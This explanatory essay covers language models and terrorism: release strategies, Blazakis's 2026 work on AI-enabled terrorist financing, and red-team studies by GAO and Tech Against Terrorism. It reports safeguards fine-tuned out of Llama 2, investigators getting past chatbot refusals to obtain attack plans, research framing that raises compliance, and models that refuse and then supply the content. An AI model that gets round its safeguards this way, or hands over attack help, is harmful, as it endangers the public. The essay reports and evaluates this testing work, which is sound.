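Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 release report, later placed these choices on a scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted (used through a simple website or app), API, downloadable and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to study but harder for anyone to control, while closed ones concentrate power in a few companies. Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it is a timetable that can end at any level, and GPT-2 ended up downloadable. The timetable can also fail,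 as it did when Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and the weights leaked 12 days later.

The copies that worried McGuffie and Newhouse appeared within about two years. By 2022 people could download GPT-J, a smaller model from the open-source group EleutherAI, and researchers could get Meta's OPT-175B, which was as large as the biggest GPT-3 model. That year Yannic Kilcher, an AI developer and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J on three years of posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan and used a bot to publish tens of thousands of new posts there. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Baele recounts that users took a long time to understand what was happening, although he names the underlying model as GPT-3 rather than GPT-J. This came close to the heavily synthetic forum that CTEC had imagined, but Kilcher did not measure whether it changed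 anyone's views. Safeguards built into a downloadable model are also easy to remove. Baele and Brace describe how the research company Palisade fine-tuned them out of Meta's Llama 2 at almost no cost.

Developers have since combined staged release with control over the weights. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic, concerned about the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview, gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Whereas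 OpenAI had released progressively larger versions of GPT-2, Anthropic gave more users access and kept the weights, so it could still restrict access later.

The best models with downloadable weights are now Chinese and are some months behind the strongest closed ones. A developer that withholds a new ability can probably delay its spread by about that long. Models that write as well as GPT-3 have been available without supervision for years, so restrictions on the newest models do little to keep extremists from producing text of that quality.

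## Terrorist financing and the record of actual use: Blazakis's later commentary, to 2026

Blazakis returned to language models in February 2026 with a paper of his own, *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models*. He wrote it for Project CRAAFT, a RUSI program on new technologies in terrorist financing, which means raising, moving or hiding money for terrorist activity. He says he is building on CTEC's 2019 study, and he asks how models could help terrorists get money. He worked on the paper from November 2025 to January 2026, mostly by reading published research, news reports and company policies.

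Blazakis credits the 2019 study with documenting that industrialized propaganda is a potential threat to international peace and stability. The study could not show this, because it had not measured the text's effect on anyone. He does not measure persuasion in the new paper either, but argues from an analogy with marketing.

### Why cheaper persuasion could bring in money

In Blazakis's account, a fundraising appeal for a violent movement works much like an advertisement. Both need a recognizable brand, an emotional story and some reason for trust, and both work better when the writer knows the audience. A language model can adapt an appeal to each culture, invent a cover story for a front charity and write comments from apparent supporters. Blazakis therefore calls models "force multipliers". A group could raise more money when an attack made the news if it already had appeals ready for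 several audiences.

Suppose one recipient in 2,000 gives $40, so each appeal brings in two cents on average. An appeal that costs ten cents to write and translate loses money, while one that costs a tenth of a cent makes a profit. The group could then afford to approach people it previously had to ignore. But it still has to reach them, keep its accounts open and collect the payments without alarming a bank. Cheap text also lets every charity and advertiser send more to readers who have no more time than before, which could lower the response rate. If the rate fell to one in 50,000, even the cheaper appeal would lose money.

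Blazakis separates direct misuse, in which a model helps write or target appeals for money, from indirect misuse, in which it helps a group get money by fraud or cyber theft, or move and hide it. The evidence is better for indirect misuse, though most of it concerns states and criminals. He cites North Korean hackers who put AI-generated content in phishing messages, Iranian operators who used ChatGPT to deceive their targets, and attempts to pass financial companies' identity checks with deepfakes (synthetic images, video or voices of people). Terrorist financiers could copy these methods, but he does not show that they have.

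Blazakis found few confirmed cases of direct misuse. His main recent example is a series of fake news broadcasts in which Islamic State supporters used synthetic presenters to read out the group's official texts. He accepts that the broadcasts do not prove widespread AI-enabled financing, and he traces no donations to them.

Blazakis concludes that AI is "an evolution rather than a revolution" in illicit finance, like crowdfunding, cryptocurrency and prepaid cards before it, but with greater scale and sophistication. The history of cryptocurrency supports the comparison. In *Terrorist Use of Hybrid Threat Finance Networks*, Davis analyzed 1,150 records and found that terrorists add digital assets to cash, banks and informal money-transfer networks without giving up the older methods.

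### Six refusals

Blazakis also compared what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid. By his reading, Google has the most detailed policy and cites particular US financial laws, while OpenAI uses broad prohibitions. Anthropic combines general terms with a detailed usage policy and reserves the right to report users who try to get around its controls. The companies' terms for Europe and the United Kingdom differ mainly because of data protection law.

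The Google part of this comparison needs checking, because the wording Blazakis quotes may come from the cryptocurrency exchange Gemini rather than Google's model of the same name. He quotes a promise to prohibit fraudulent transactions and report suspicious activity, which would fit a financial company's terms better than a chatbot's.

Blazakis sent two requests to each company's model to see whether the policies worked. One asked for material Hamas could use to advertise its need for money. The other asked, supposedly for a novel, how to launder drug money through businesses in a real New Jersey county. The models refused all six requests.

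The second request did not concern terrorism, and its fictional excuse barely hid its purpose, so the test went slightly beyond openly illicit requests. The test was still very small. A model that complied with 39% of such requests would refuse six in a row about one time in twenty. Blazakis calls the results illustrative and lists methods he did not try, including coded language, encoded text and more elaborate role-play.

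He also points out that real fundraisers would not announce themselves as Hamas. They might pose as a charity that collects donations to rebuild cultural heritage, and then divert the money. A request for help with that charity's fundraising would contain nothing for a model to refuse, because the crime is diverting the money afterward.

### Refusals and official lists

When refusing the first request, all three models mentioned that Hamas is a designated group. Their refusals may depend partly on the kind of official lists that Blazakis's old office helped to compile. This is only an inference from three replies, and the models might refuse a similar request about an unlisted violent group just as firmly. A researcher could test this by requesting the same material for listed and unlisted groups with similar records.

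Thomas Brzozowski, a former Justice Department counsel for domestic terrorism, said in Michigan Public's *As Trump talks of designating antifa a foreign terrorist group* (2025) that social media companies take their cues from the government on which groups are dangerous. If AI companies do the same, a questionable designation could make models refuse legitimate requests, and a missing one could leave a gap in what they refuse.

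Blazakis has criticized the government's recent use of terrorist labels. In September 2025 President Trump signed an order that called antifa, a loose movement against fascism, a domestic terrorist organization, although no law provides for such a designation. In November the State Department listed four European groups as terrorist organizations. In Defense One's *The antifa terrorism threat the Trump administration describes does not exist* (2026), Blazakis objected that antifa has no leader, membership roll or funding structure, and that none of the four European groups had killed anyone. "The bar was never this low", he wrote, and he warned that the list would lose its deterrent power. The State Department argues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that far-left attacks and plots have risen sharply since 2016 and now outnumber those of any other ideology in the United States.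 Even if that count is right, it does not make antifa an organization, as the law requires for a foreign designation.

### What Blazakis recommends

Blazakis presents his recommendations as preparation for a threat that may grow, and he prefers them to broad censorship:

- Model providers should track AI-generated material across platforms, with shared watermarks or cryptographic signatures, so that others can recognize coordinated campaigns.
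- Financial institutions should add AI detection to their closer checks on risky customers, especially unknown charities that raise money for conflict zones. They should also watch for sudden rises in donations after violent events and for front organizations that use AI to look legitimate.
- Regulators should require regular penetration testing, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards. They should also arrange for technology companies to share information with financial intelligence units, and standardize reports of suspected AI-enabled financial crime.
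- Civil society groups should monitor AI-generated appeals, develop early warning signs and educate the public about deepfakes.
- All of these groups should explore joint measures, such as limiting the spread of posts that resemble terrorist fundraising, keeping permanent records of how content originated, and forming new public–private working groups.

The proposal to track text is the most ambitious of these. A cryptographic signature is normally stored in a record attached to a file, so it is lost when someone copies the words into a new post. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the words themselves. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model chooses more often from one half. Anyone with the key can then count the words from that half.

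If the model chooses favored words 70% of the time, a 200-word appeal contains about 140 of them, when chance would produce about 100. Fewer than one in ten million human texts of that length would contain 140 or more. A 30-word comment contains about 21, when chance would produce about 15, and roughly one in fifty human comments would contain at least 21. A watermark could therefore identify long appeals much more reliably than the short comments that had worried CTEC in 2019. Paraphrase and translation weaken the watermark, and someone who has a model's weights can generate text without it.

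Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model wrote the text, and honest charities use models too. Suppose that ten of 10,000 fundraising campaigns are fronts, that all ten use a model, and that half of the honest ones do. A perfect detector would flag about 5,000 campaigns to find those ten. A watermark that identified the account behind the text would help more, because an investigator could then see that twenty supposedly separate charities used the same account. But it would also let companies trace what ordinary users write. Blazakis acknowledges that providers must balance security against privacy and free expression.

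His advice to banks on identity checks is less controversial. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, a RUSI paper on how states finance weapons programs, Arnold also advises financial institutions to strengthen those checks against deepfakes.

### Other remarks on AI

Blazakis returned to information sharing in May 2026, when he told ACAMS Today that he wanted government, banks and AI companies to work together as a "troika". He said AI companies' safety teams are very small compared with those of social media companies. He also urged Anthropic to share Claude Mythos with large banks, so that they could prepare before a country such as North Korea obtained it through theft or a leak. He described the model as able to break sophisticated encryption, whereas Epoch AI's review had credited it with an ability to exploit flaws in software.

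In the same interview he also said that people who worship a language model might turn violent if someone takes it away, and that people who see AI as a threat to human existence might be equally dangerous. As an example of the latter he gave the Zizians, a group that he said had carried out several attacks in the United States.

He seems to have said little else about AI in public since 2019. He discussed his briefing in a RUSI webinar with Tom Keatinge, who directs RUSI's Centre for Finance and Security. His 2026 book, *Terror Disrupted*, covers how governments and companies track terrorist money, including cryptocurrency. RUSI's notes for *Can Terrorist Financing Ever Be Stopped?*, a podcast about the book, do not list AI among the subjects.

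### Harder tests than six requests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, ran something close to the penetration tests Blazakis wanted, though it tested for help with attacks, not financing. In spring 2026 its investigators covertly questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the requests triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals or account suspensions, but the investigators got around them with common techniques and obtained a feasible attack plan from each in less than 12 hours.

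GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The platforms had assembled the plans from existing information in hours instead of weeks or months. Three of the four platforms had refused Blazakis's requests, so a first refusal is weak evidence of what a persistent user can get.

A broader test came from Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that helps technology companies deal with terrorist content. It put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, each as a single question with no follow-up. According to Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), 57% of responses were full refusals, and around a third gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. In 15% of responses the model began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. (ICCT, a counterterrorism think tank in The Hague, later summarized the result as a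 third of *models*, which is a different claim.)

The testers also measured whether a simple disguise made models more compliant, a question Blazakis had left largely to future research. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when they presented the same request as research. Results varied widely between models, with Claude among the safest, so a test of three companies' products cannot represent the whole market.

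Two of the 27 were open models with their safety controls removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of prompts and all compliance counted as usable help, excluding these two would lower the overall figure from a third to about 28%. Their results matter more for Blazakis's proposals than for the average, because terrorists can run such models offline, where no provider can monitor their use or watermark their output.

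In a commentary, West Point's Combating Terrorism Center defends the focus on a model's willingness to help because developers can test and improve safeguards between releases. But willingness does not show how much a real attacker would gain. The July test also covered only English and 26 of the 151 types of use that Tech Against Terrorism had identified. The organization calls its results a conservative minimum.

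By October it had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that a model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. A model that gave such an answer once in a hundred tries would have a 95% chance of failing over 300 requests. This strictness is reasonable because an attacker may need only one good answer, but the result does not mean that three in five models usually help.

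### Plots and Boko Haram

Evidence of actual use also grew in 2026. Tech Against Terrorism has logged over 30 publicly known cases in which terrorists, violent extremists or mass attackers got practical help from AI, and it links those cases to more than 70 deaths. This does not establish that the attacks would have failed without AI.

ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, October 2026) examines twelve violent plots in which people used chatbots. It covers Europe and North America, where the authors had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the start of 2025, and focuses on preparation for violence rather than propaganda. Such counts can miss users whom police never noticed. Without the number of comparable plots that did not involve AI, they also cannot show whether AI makes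 plots more common or more likely to succeed.

The most detailed evidence comes from northeast Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy interviewed former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group with two main factions. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees said both factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, adds that this use began years ago.

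Her findings are hard to reconcile with the view that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticize treating violent extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology. If Juelich's interviewees are right, Boko Haram did adopt AI quickly, though its skill is less certain. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to learn a motorcycle stunt from a film, and that eighteen fighters died in training while eight managed the stunt.

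Terrorists may also use AI widely without it changing terrorism much. A chatbot often speeds up what a terrorist could already do with a search engine, and people still usually come to violence through personal ties and grievances. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI will reinforce existing trends, such as lone attackers and digital propaganda, rather than create entirely new forms of terrorism. Blazakis made a similar judgment about financing. Juelich is more alarmed, but she too describes the group's use of AI as conventional so far. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that she acknowledges the limits of her research.

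Former members can report what they used and whether they thought it helped. To find out whether AI made Boko Haram more dangerous, researchers would need to compare the group's operations before and after it adopted AI, or compare units that adopted AI at different times.
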